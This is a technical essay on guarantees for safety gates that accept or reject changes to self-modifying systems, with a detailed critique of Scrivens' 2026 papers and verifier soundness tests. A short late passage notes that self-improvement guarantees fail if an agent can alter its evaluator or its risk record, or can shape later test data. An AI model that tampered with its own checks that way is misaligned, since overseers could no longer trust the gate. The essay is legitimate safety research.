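*Ensembles* train several classifiers and combine their votes. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, split n samples into three equal parts, train a classifier on each part and take the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the classifiers are wrong. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, its error rate is at most

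10^7 × (d + ln(1/δ′))/n.

This bound has the same form as the lower bound, so no larger or cleverer ensemble can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The constant is so large that, for d = 4 and δ′ = 0.01, the formula gives an error rate below 100% only after 86 million samples, although the method may do far better than the proof shows. *Bagging Is an Optimal PAC Learner* proves the same kind of optimality for bagging, a common method that trains each classifier on a random resample of the data. Requiring a unanimous vote would make a gate stricter, but all the classifiers can still be wrong about the same unseen case.

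Most classifiers produce a score, and engineers can raise the score required for acceptance. Suppose they set this threshold at the highest score among 999 fresh unsafe examples. By the argument behind conformal prediction, the next unsafe case from the same source still has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher. A stricter threshold lowers this chance but also rejects more safe cases. Unless the threshold rejects every unseen case, the labels alone cannot rule out that an unsafe one will score above it.

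### The tightest rectangle

Some learned gates have a false-accept rate of exactly zero, given a strong enough assumption. Suppose a machine is safe exactly when its temperature and speed both lie within certain unknown limits, so that the safe settings form a rectangle on a chart of temperature against speed. A gate that accepts only the settings inside the smallest rectangle containing every safe example then has no false accepts.

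This gate never accepts an unsafe setting. Its rectangle is the smallest that contains every safe example. The true rectangle also contains them all, so the gate's rectangle lies inside it. The guarantee holds for any set of safe examples, however small, and it holds against an adversary. With only one safe example, though, the gate's rectangle is a single point, so the gate is almost useless.

Random sampling matters only for the true-accept rate. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the gate wrongly rejects at most a share ε of all cases if the number of samples is at least

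4 ln(4/δ′)/ε.

To prove this, we draw a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample contains an example in every strip, all the safe settings that the gate rejects lie within the strips. The sample misses any particular strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, and there are four strips. For ε = δ′ = 1%, the formula gives 2,397 samples.

The guarantee fails if the safe settings do not form a rectangle. Suppose temperature and speed are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the machine is safe only when they differ by less than 0.1. Safe examples at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) produce a rectangle that contains (0.1, 0.9), which is unsafe. A false label can also cause false accepts. If the true limits are 0.2 and 0.8 for both quantities and someone labels (1, 0.5) as safe, the gate will accept temperatures up to 1.

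No finite sample can confirm the assumption that the safe set is a rectangle, because the labels would be the same if the set were a rectangle with one unseen point missing. An unsafe example inside the gate's rectangle would prove the assumption false. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the machine's physics or design.

### Learners that abstain

Other classes allow the same kind of guarantee if the classifier may decline to answer. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, define a learner as *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for positive cases, "no" only for negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require the learner to be *useful*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ′, its program outputs "I don't know" on at most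 a share ε of cases.

The method keeps every candidate rule that agrees with the labels so far, and answers only if they all give the same answer. The true rule is among the original candidates, and correct labels never eliminate it, so a unanimous answer must be right. For example, suppose a machine is safe below an unknown temperature, and labelled examples show that 40 °C is safe and 60 °C is unsafe. Every remaining rule classifies temperatures up to 40 °C as safe and those from 60 °C upwards as unsafe, so the method abstains only between the two, and a gate treats an abstention as a rejection.

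The list of candidates can become too long to handle. Rivest and Sloan avoid this with a teacher who breaks a complicated rule into simple parts, each with a manageable number of candidates. In one of their examples, a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependant, the learner first learns parts such as "my child or my parent", then combines them. If the finished program meets a rare case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, it can abstain instead of misclassifying her.

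El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method whose error is certain to be zero can answer more often. If another method answers where two of the remaining rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them, and that rule could be the true one. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a similar proof but notes that a method might abstain less if its error only had to be zero with high probability.

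For a class of N rules, the share of cases on which the method abstains is, with probability at least 1 − δ′, at most

(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ′))/m.

With 1,000 rules, 100,000 samples and δ′ = 0.01, the bound is 0.7%. An ordinary learner from the same class can guarantee an error rate of 0.7% with only about 1,650 samples, so certainty requires roughly 60 times as much data in this example. The gap widens with larger classes because the number of samples an ordinary learner needs grows with the logarithm of N instead of N itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that, in the worst case, their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

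With infinitely many rules, the method may have to reject almost everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with rules that separate safe from unsafe points by a straight line. All the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs between them. The only points that every line fitting the sample classifies as safe are those inside a polygon whose corners are safe examples. The safe arc touches this polygon only at the corners, so every other point on the arc is in doubt. However large the finite sample, the probability that the gate is allowed to accept the next random point is zero.

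This arrangement is artificial. If the points instead come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of rejected cases falls towards zero as the sample grows. They also describe a fast test that rejects a new point x if a straight line can separate the data both when x is labelled safe and when it is labelled unsafe.

For a general class, the worst-case share of abstentions depends on the class's *star number*. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains one base rule and, for each case in the set, another rule that differs from the base rule only on that case within the set. Temperature limits have a star number of 2. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the abstention rate falls to zero under every distribution if and only if the star number is finite.

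All these results assume that the labels are correct and that the true rule is among the candidates the learner considers. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, studied what happens without these assumptions. Under some conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best candidate rule on the cases it answers. But the learner may still make false accepts if that rule does.

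### A grid of tests and a valid Lipschitz constant

With a valid Lipschitz constant L, a positive score at one test input rules out violations at nearby inputs, so a grid of tests can certify a whole region. If every input lies within distance r of some test, and every test scores above L × r, the region contains no violations. A lower positive score does not prove a violation, but the tests near that point have to be closer together to certify the region. *SurCo* (2022) uses the same reasoning to show how densely training examples must cover a region before predictions from the nearest example are accurate everywhere.

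This is consistent with the argument from two worlds, because the constant L rules out the bad world. If an unsafe input lay near a test that scored well, the score would have to fall faster than L allows. The tests only show that the score is high enough at the tested inputs.

The obstacle, as before, is the number of tests. Take a cube with sides of length 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any single input. Tests placed at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 along each side give a covering radius of 0.05:

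| Inputs | Tests | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |

If L is defined using straight-line distance, more tests are needed, because the corners of each small cube are further from its centre. In ten dimensions, a regular grid then needs about 10^15 points. Any arrangement needs at least 4 × 10^12, because it takes that many balls of radius 0.05 to match the volume of the whole cube.

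### When the constant comes from samples

The proof no longer holds if the Lipschitz constant L is only estimated from the same tests, for example as the steepest slope between any two of them. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that L is the steepest slope over the whole region, so partial sampling can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound.

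For the network with the dip, 10,000 random samples have about a 98% chance of producing a false certificate. If they miss the dip, the steepest slope among them is 1, while the true constant is 1,200,001. All the samples score at least 0.5, and the gaps between them are almost certainly far smaller than 0.5, so the calculation with L = 1 would certify the whole range as safe even though the network fails at 0.3.

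Some methods bound the probability of such an error. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers n uniform random samples of a function with k inputs. The chance that no pair of samples gives an estimate within a tolerance t of the true constant is at most

3 exp(−nκ t^(2k−1)),

where κ depends on k. In the worst case the function is steepest at a single spot, and two samples have to land near it on opposite sides. With t = 0.1, the factor t^(2k−1) falls from 10^-3 for two inputs to 10^-19 for ten, so the same assurance takes about 10^16 times as many samples, before any change in κ.

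*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) instead gives a PAC guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the estimated slope fails on less than a fraction ε of data drawn from the sampling distribution. This may be good enough for some purposes, but a violation can still go undetected at a single steep spot.

### Safe exploration

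In some applications even the tests have to be safe. An engineer tuning a robot's controller may have thousands of possible settings to compare, and a bad one could crash the robot. *SafeOpt*, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a few settings already known to be safe and uses each result to decide which others it may try.

SafeOpt models the unknown safety score with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives every untested setting a predicted score and a standard deviation s, which grows with distance from the tested settings. SafeOpt tests a setting only if the prediction minus β × s is at least zero, where β sets the degree of caution. Each test reduces s for nearby settings, so the set of permitted settings can gradually expand.

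*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, every setting it tests is safe. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- at least one starting setting is safe;
- random noise in the measurements rarely takes extreme values;
- the safety score belongs to a particular family of functions, and its *norm*, a number that is larger for functions with more or steeper wiggles, is at most a known number B.

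The family of functions depends on the engineer's choice of *kernel*, a formula for how similar the scores of two settings should be. The theorem makes no assumption about how likely different functions are, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided its norm is at most B.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes the case without measurement noise, where SafeOpt can use β = B and its guarantee holds with certainty instead of with high probability. Like a Lipschitz constant, a valid B limits how much the function can change between tested points.

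Suppose the predicted score is 1 and s is 0.3. With B = 2, the lower limit is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so SafeOpt may test the setting. If the function's norm is really 4, the limit should have been 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the test could cause a crash.

Engineers rarely have a good way to choose B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports experiments in which too low a value of B easily led to safety violations. If B is very high, the algorithm may get stuck because it cannot prove any new setting safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot currently derive B from what they usually know about a system, so they cannot ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

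Some researchers estimate the norm from test results instead. This raises the same difficulty as estimating a Lipschitz constant, because a function fitted to the data tends to have a lower norm than the true function, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes. Its algorithm therefore deliberately overestimates the norm, and its safety guarantee is statistical. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier algorithm that estimates the norm, also offers only "probably approximately correct" safety.

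*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* argues that a safety guarantee should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and judge reliable. Its algorithm, LoSBO, replaces the norm with a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. An engineer can sometimes derive these limits from physical facts, such as a motor's maximum force or a sensor's rated accuracy.

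## What did the 2026 work on gates for self-modifying systems show?

A self-modifying system changes its own parameters repeatedly, so a gate that checks the changes has to be right many times in a row. Arsenios Scrivens (2026) argued in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that a classifier used as the gate will eventually either let unsafe changes through or block almost all progress, and that a simple verifier can avoid both problems. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested the idea on small robot controllers and one language model. Much of the mathematics is correct and useful, but the contrast between classifiers and verifiers is weaker than the papers claim, and the experiments do not establish zero false accepts.

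### Two conditions on a long run of decisions

At step n the system proposes a new parameter setting, and the gate accepts or rejects it with false-accept rate δ_n and true-accept rate TPR_n. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

- bounded risk: δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … is finite;
- continued progress: TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + … is infinite.

The risk condition matters because small risks add up. Suppose δ is 1% at every step, every proposal is unsafe and the decisions are independent. The chance of no false accepts in 500 steps is then 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If δ_n is 0.01/n² instead, the rates add up to about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most 1.6%. Mistakes can also be permanent, since rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*).

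The progress condition excludes a gate that rejects everything. If every proposal is safe, the sum of the true-accept rates is the expected number of acceptances, so a finite sum means the system eventually stops changing. However, the condition doesn't measure how much each accepted change achieves, so a gate can meet it by forever accepting tiny changes that keep the system near its starting point.

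### Why a low false-accept rate forces a low true-accept rate

Suppose the gate receives features x of each proposal, such as a few summary numbers. Let ℓ(x) be the *likelihood ratio*, the probability density of x among safe proposals divided by its density among unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that any set of feature values with positive probability among safe proposals also has positive probability among unsafe ones.

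Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. The true-accept rate is then an average over unsafe proposals:

TPR = average of (ℓ(x) if x is in A, otherwise 0).

Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, turns this into

TPR ≤ C × δ^β, where C = (average of ℓ(x)^(1/(1−β)) over unsafe proposals)^(1−β)

for any β between 0 and 1. A small δ means that unsafe proposals rarely land in A. Safe proposals can land there often only if ℓ is enormous on A, and a finite C limits how much of that is possible.

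For example, suppose the feature is a single score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for unsafe proposals and on Δ for safe ones. With Δ = 1 and β = 2/3, C is about 2.72, so a gate with a false-accept rate of one in a million has a true-accept rate of at most 2.72 in 10,000.

If the gate becomes stricter over time, with δ_n at most c/n^p for some p above 1, the bound gives TPR_n ≤ C × c^β / n^(pβ). These terms have a finite sum whenever pβ is above 1, so if C is finite for some β above 1/p, the gate meets the risk condition but fails the progress condition. For δ_n = 0.01/n² and the bell curves above, the true-accept rates add up to less than 0.46. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average in an infinite run. Retraining the gate or combining several classifiers does not help, because the bound holds for every set A.

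Scrivens concedes an exception for risk schedules that shrink more slowly than any such power law, such as δ_n = 1/(n ln² n). These risks still have a finite sum, but the bound no longer implies that the true-accept rates do too. With bell curves, the best classifier meets both conditions under this schedule. As δ shrinks, the ratio TPR/δ grows faster than any power of ln(1/δ), so it eventually exceeds ln² n. From then on the true-accept rates stay above 1/n, so their sum is infinite. The companion paper's introduction therefore goes too far when it says that no classifier can meet both conditions if the groups overlap.

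### The ceiling for a finite run

Real systems run for a finite number of steps, and for them Scrivens gives an exact limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the gate with the highest true-accept rate for a given δ is the one that accepts the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. For the two bell curves, its true-accept rate is

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Let B be the total of the false-accept rates over N steps. Doubling δ less than doubles the TPR, so the best plan is to spend the budget evenly, with δ = B/N at each step. The true-accept rates then add up to

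N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

For N = 1,000,000, B = 1 and Δ = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.753. Adding 1 gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is 0.0000872, so the ceiling is about 87 acceptances in a million safe proposals. Even this budget would leave a 63% chance of at least one false accept if all million proposals were unsafe.

The ceiling grows slowly with the length of the run, from about 33 at 10,000 steps to 87 at a million. It depends far more on the separation Δ:

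| Separation Δ | Ceiling for N = 1,000,000 and B = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

Scrivens compares the 87 with 500,000 acceptances for a verifier that accepts half of all safe proposals. A classifier whose features gave a separation of 5 could beat that verifier, but the separations measured in three simulated robot tasks were only 0.059 to 0.091. No threshold makes a classifier with such poor features useful over a long run.

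### A gate made from a margin

The proposed alternative is the certificate from a margin and a Lipschitz constant, with parameters in place of inputs. It starts from a controller θ0 that simulation has shown to be safe in a fixed list of scenarios. The margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in those scenarios. The constant L limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts a setting θ if

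distance(θ, θ0) < m/L.

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in any listed scenario. If m and L are valid, this gate is sound. The accepted settings form a ball around θ0, and checking a proposal takes one distance calculation.

The guarantee covers only the listed scenarios. Scrivens fairly replies that classifiers are limited too, because their accuracy is known only for the distribution that produced their training data. But the list of scenarios is finite, so a simpler alternative is to check safety directly by simulating all of them. In the main experiment, this took 410 milliseconds per proposal, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the ball gate. The ball gate's advantage is speed, but it rejects every safe setting outside the ball.

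A single ball also limits how much a controller can improve. In one experiment, Scrivens improved a controller's performance by 2.95% before it had used 95% of the radius. To go further, the method moves the centre to the best setting found, simulates the scenarios again, and calculates a new margin and radius. Ten successive balls raised performance by 10.4%, but in the run shown in detail the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 because the optimiser pushed the robot closer to the obstacles.

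On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the margin instead grew from 2.88 to 5.61, and Scrivens calls it remarkable that improvement made the system safer. But a controller counted as safe in that task if its average reward was at least −20. Reward was also the goal, so improving at the task raised the measured safety too.

### What the classifier experiments measured

The main test system was a controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. Each proposed change added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. About 19% of such changes to a safe controller left it safe.

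Scrivens tried 18 classifier configurations. Three were gates designed for the task:

| Gate | Average δ | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained once | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Network retrained every 50 steps | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hand-built safety function with an adaptive boundary | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The retrained network rejected everything after step 42. The other 15 configurations combined standard classifiers with different features and learned from 1,000 labelled controllers. In each case, the sum of the true-accept rates was at most about 1.5 times the sum of the false-accept rates. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still had a true-accept sum of 66 and a false-accept sum of 52.

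Five classifiers did no better on any of three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with controllers of 496 to 1,824 parameters. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, all five had higher totals for false accepts than for true accepts.

These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they hardly test the theorem. Each standard classifier ran at a fixed threshold, so its false-accept rate stayed roughly constant, and any constant rate above zero has an infinite sum. By this criterion, even a classifier with a constant δ of one in a trillion would fail. The theorem is about gates that become stricter at a set pace, which these did not. The overlap assumption also does not hold for ten of the 15 configurations, which received all 240 raw parameters. Their errors are what one would expect from learning a complicated rule from 1,000 examples.

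The comparison with the ball gate also used different proposals. The ball around the 240-parameter controller had a radius of 0.0073, while a typical proposal in the classifier tests moved the parameters by 0.155, about 21 times as far. For noise of standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the chance that a proposal lands in a ball of radius r is

P(χ² < r²/σ²),

where χ² is a sum of d squared standard normal numbers. With d = 240, r = 0.0073 and σ = 0.01, this is about 10^-268. At this scale the ball gate accepted nothing in the experiment. It accepted all 500 proposals only after Scrivens reduced σ to 0.00033, making each step 30 times shorter. By contrast, a "safety shield" that ran the full simulation made no false accepts and still accepted many of the safe proposals.

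### What "100% soundness" rests on

Scrivens uses "100% soundness" to mean only that every sampled change inside the ball was safe. For the 240-parameter controller, all 200 random changes passed. By the clean-trial formula, up to 1.5% of the ball could still be unsafe at 95% confidence.

The proof that the ball is safe does not need these samples, but it does need a valid L. Scrivens obtained an L of 44.57 for this controller by measuring the effect of 300 sampled changes and multiplying the steepest slope by 2.5. Sampled slopes can fall far short of the true constant, as the network with the narrow dip showed, and nothing guarantees that a factor of 2.5 is enough.

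The method failed in one experiment, in which Scrivens added obstacles to the Reacher task and ran a chain of ten balls with each of five random seeds. Four seeds produced no false accepts, but one produced 6 in 400 checks. A valid certificate excludes every violation inside the ball, so even one false accept proves that L was too low or the margin too high. That seed's false-accept rate was only 1.5%, but a sampling-based gate can also achieve a low rate.

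The papers make a stronger claim for controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters. For these, Scrivens also calculated "analytical" constants and described the result, δ = 0, as unconditional. A valid L has to limit the slope at every setting in the ball. Neither of the two published calculations shows this:

- One follows how small parameter changes would alter the path of the central controller. This gives the slope at the centre only.
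- The other uses Gronwall's inequality, a standard tool for bounding how fast solutions of differential equations drift apart. The published formula uses one fixed set of weights, with no allowance for how they vary across the ball. It also limits changes in the controller's output, although the margin is a distance between the robot and an obstacle.

The slope at the centre is not enough to certify the settings around it. If the safety score is 1 − θ² and safety requires a score above 0, then at θ = 0 the margin m is 1 and the slope is 0. This would certify every setting, but the score reaches 0 at θ = 1. One can fix this by choosing a trial radius, calculating a slope limit L that holds everywhere within it, and certifying the smaller of the trial radius and m/L. Interval methods can provide such limits. The analytical balls are so small that the slope may hardly change inside them, so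 the certificates may well be true, but the published argument does not prove it.

Even if the analytical constants are valid, they make the gate much less useful. For 17,408 parameters, the sampled constant was 8.5 and the analytical one was 6,533. The analytical radius is therefore about 770 times smaller, at 0.00003. The proposal sizes that Scrivens lists as suitable match the larger, sampled radius, so the analytical gate would accept almost no proposals of those sizes.

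*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* names a script for each experiment, but its public deposit contains only the PDF, which makes the experiments harder to check.

### GPT-2 and Qwen

Both language-model experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the added matrices had 147,456 parameters. Scrivens defined a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. This definition tests whether the model still works but doesn't test whether its answers are harmful.

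The margin was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, which gives a radius of 97. Scrivens instead capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. All 50 sampled changes within the cap were safe, which is consistent with up to 5.8% of the ball being unsafe. Of 100 larger changes, 8 were unsafe, all at more than 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of the 8 lay closer than 97, the estimated L was wrong.

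For the second model, the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Scrivens trained about 1.26 million added parameters for 200 steps. The safety test was 10 adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 158 steps because they stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 left it, and each time the procedure reran the prompts and started a new ball. The model passed every test and was still safe at the end.

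The results were worse with 50 prompts. The gate accepted 151 steps without a test, and the model failed 20 of the 49 tests it took. Scrivens says that the guarantee of δ = 0 does not depend on which safety test is used. But the model was unsafe at the end, so the procedure had not kept it safe, whatever the acceptance rate.

The calculation divided a margin of 1.0, which is itself doubtful, by a constant of 90.59 to get a radius of 0.011. The final scores of 1.0 and 0.98 suggest that the margin was the share of prompts the model handled safely. If so, a model that scored 1.0 on 50 prompts had a real margin of at most 0.02, because 0.98 already counted as unsafe. A pass rate also changes in jumps, which no finite Lipschitz constant can bound.

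For language models, Scrivens also derives a formula for L from the weights and concludes that about two training steps would fit inside a provably safe ball for a model of Qwen's size. The derivation correctly includes how much later layers can magnify a change in an earlier one, but the formula used to calculate the reported radii omits this. If each of 27 later layers could double a change, a change in the first layer could grow 134 million times, and the safe radius for that layer would shrink accordingly.

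### Do safe and unsafe parameters overlap?

Scrivens claims that classifiers and verifiers differ in kind. Under the overlap assumption, any classifier with δ = 0 also has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0, whereas the ball gate has δ = 0 and a positive TPR. Both results can hold, but only if the two gates use different information.

In the papers' own model, each parameter setting is either safe or unsafe, so the safe and unsafe sets don't overlap. If the gate receives all the parameters, the overlap assumption is therefore false, the constant C is infinite and the bound sets no limit. The sets can overlap only after the gate has reduced the parameters to features that lose information.

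For the machine that is safe only when its temperature and speed differ by less than 0.1, safe and unsafe states overlap if the gate receives only the temperature. Every temperature is safe at some speeds and unsafe at others, so no threshold on temperature can separate the two groups. The overlap disappears when the gate receives both numbers. The gate may still make mistakes if it has to learn the rule from examples, but not because of the Hölder bound.

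The ball gate also accepts some parameter settings and rejects others, so it works like a classifier with a single feature, the distance from θ0, and a threshold of m/L. If it has δ = 0 and a positive TPR, then safe proposals reach the ball with positive probability and unsafe ones never do, which the overlap assumption forbids. The gates differ in how their thresholds are justified, because a valid L proves that everything inside the ball is safe, which labelled examples alone cannot do.

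Scrivens defends the assumption by arguing that if a perfect rule existed, no gate would be needed. But a perfect rule can exist without anyone knowing it or being able to compute it efficiently. The theory paper also states that every small neighbourhood in feature space contains both safe and unsafe cases, but the full geometric argument is missing from the appendix where it is supposed to appear. The claim is plausible for 13 summary numbers computed from 240 parameters, but it cannot hold for the parameters themselves, since any safe setting with a positive margin and a valid L has a neighbourhood with no unsafe settings.

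harryfloyd's essay *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification* accepts the contrast as stated and cites the experiments to argue that a classifier is the wrong kind of object for the job. It defines a verifier as something that produces evidence others can check. A ball gate would meet that definition if its L were proved, but not if L were only estimated.

### The author's replies and limits

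Scrivens anticipates the objection that a certificate based on an estimated L is as uncertain as a good classifier. Scrivens replies that a classifier's errors are unavoidable when the groups overlap, whereas a valid L exists and better engineering could find it. This is a good reason to work on computing L, but it does not make the present estimates safe to rely on. In the obstacle task, wrong estimates led to false accepts.

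To the objection that no real system runs forever, Scrivens answers with the finite ceiling. That answer holds as long as the separation stays fixed. The papers also list cases outside their scope:

- safe and unsafe changes that the features separate perfectly;
- parameters that take only discrete values, as in heavily compressed models;
- margins so large that no proposed change could cross them;
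- short runs with a generous risk budget;
- systems that restrict changes in advance to a region already known to be safe.

By the paper's own terms, the impossibility theorem does not apply to a gate that sees all the parameters, because the theorem excludes perfectly separated cases. Scrivens also acknowledges that the experiments did not include an adversary who chooses the changes.

A separate argument in the theory paper partly holds. A learned gate needs more and more labels to keep lowering its error rate. If each step supplies a fixed number of new labels, the total supply at step n is proportional to n. Scrivens estimates that an error rate falling as 1/n^p requires n^(2p) labels, which is the rate for noisy labels. If the labels are correct and the true rule is in a known class, n^p labels are enough up to constant factors, but this still grows faster than n when p is above 1. The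 shortage applies to the worst-case distribution and to the total error rate, so a gate could avoid it by rejecting more.

### Gates that gather more evidence

The ceiling of 87 assumes that the gate has no more information about the millionth proposal than about the first. If the overlap comes from noisy measurements, averaging 36 independent ones raises the separation from 1 to 6 and the ceiling from 87 to about 890,000. Averaging does not help if the measurements leave out the information that matters, as with the gate that measures only temperature.

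A sampling-based gate can therefore keep accepting changes while its total risk stays bounded. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a gate for changes meant to improve a system's average score. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.) The k-th test has at most a 0.05/(k(k + 1)) chance of wrongly accepting a change. These limits add up to 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the average score is at most 5%.

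The stricter tests need more data, but not much more. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1 and a change improves it by 0.1. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 comparisons are enough to accept the change with 90% probability at the first test, and about 9,900 are enough at the millionth.

In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a gate that used only eight comparisons per decision accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. The full gate accepted none in any run, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error in every test also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the full gate, so the experiment does not show that the shared budget was necessary.

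Wu and colleagues also show that such a gate must stall if the likelihood ratio of each test's evidence never exceeds a fixed number M, because the expected number of acceptances is then finite. The same reasoning gives a simpler version of the Scrivens theorem. If ℓ(x) never exceeds M, then TPR ≤ M × δ for every gate, so the true-accept rates add up to at most M times the total risk. This version has no exception for slow schedules, but it does not apply to bell curves, because their likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

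A system may also be useful without accepting infinitely many changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes a gate that accepts a change only if it clearly lowers the error on separate validation data and keeps the model within a class of limited complexity. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so with τ = 0.01 the gate can accept at most 100 changes. The gate therefore fails the progress condition even though it works as intended.

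These guarantees limit the probability of a bad decision about an average. Wu and colleagues note that theirs does not limit rare catastrophic losses, and it holds only if the system cannot alter the evaluator or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on their gate for language-model agents that edit their own prompts and tools. Such an agent influences the data that later tests use, and Sengupta leaves as an open conjecture whether the guarantees still hold. The coding experiments did not settle this because the live runs left out the gate on the agent's edits to save time.

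## How often do verifiers certify something false, and how is their soundness checked?

The ball gate for robot controllers accepted unsafe changes because it relied on an unproved Lipschitz constant. Established verifiers use methods with published soundness proofs, but those proofs cover only the mathematics. The program implementing a method can still contain a coding error, call a faulty solver, or misread the file that describes the problem. Nobody knows how often such faults produce false certificates in general. In one set of tests on networks with known violations, individual verifiers certified between zero and 14% of the violations as absent.

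A verifier that uses a correct method can still issue a false certificate if it misreads the specification file. Suppose a specification describes a violation as "score ≤ 0" and the verifier reads it as "score < 0". If the network's lowest score is exactly 0, the verifier will correctly prove that no score is below 0 and issue a false certificate. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the specification format of the field's annual competition, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

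### Networks with planted violations

Verifiers are hard to test on difficult questions because nobody knows the right answers. If one tool outputs "holds" and no other tool finds a violation, the certificate may be true, or there may be a violation that is hard to find.

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic design as large language models. No participant could find a violation, but the certificates later proved unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

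In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by training networks with violations in known places. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, gave each a random label, and drew a box around it. For each network they chose ten boxes and picked a point near a corner of each. They then trained the network to misclassify these points but classify the rest of each box correctly. Ten more boxes per network had no planted violation, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

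The two training goals conflict, and ordinary training could not meet both. Zhou and colleagues made two changes:

- Training stopped pushing a planted point towards the wrong class once that class led by 0.01. A larger lead made the violation easier for attacks to find.
- In each round, an attack searched the boxes for misclassified points, and the network trained on the results. Training on only the latest points undid earlier progress, so the researchers kept the points from the last 300 rounds. In experiments without this memory, none of the planted violations stayed hidden.

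All 260 planted points became real violations. The researchers then ran much stronger attacks, one of which used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded the 54 boxes in which these attacks succeeded. That left 206 hidden violations in 26 networks, so any "holds" verdict on one of the remaining boxes is false.

The counts below follow from the percentages Zhou and colleagues report for each network. Two of the verifiers can split a problem by neurons or by inputs.

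| Verifier | False certificates | Hidden violations tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

(PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the vision transformers.)

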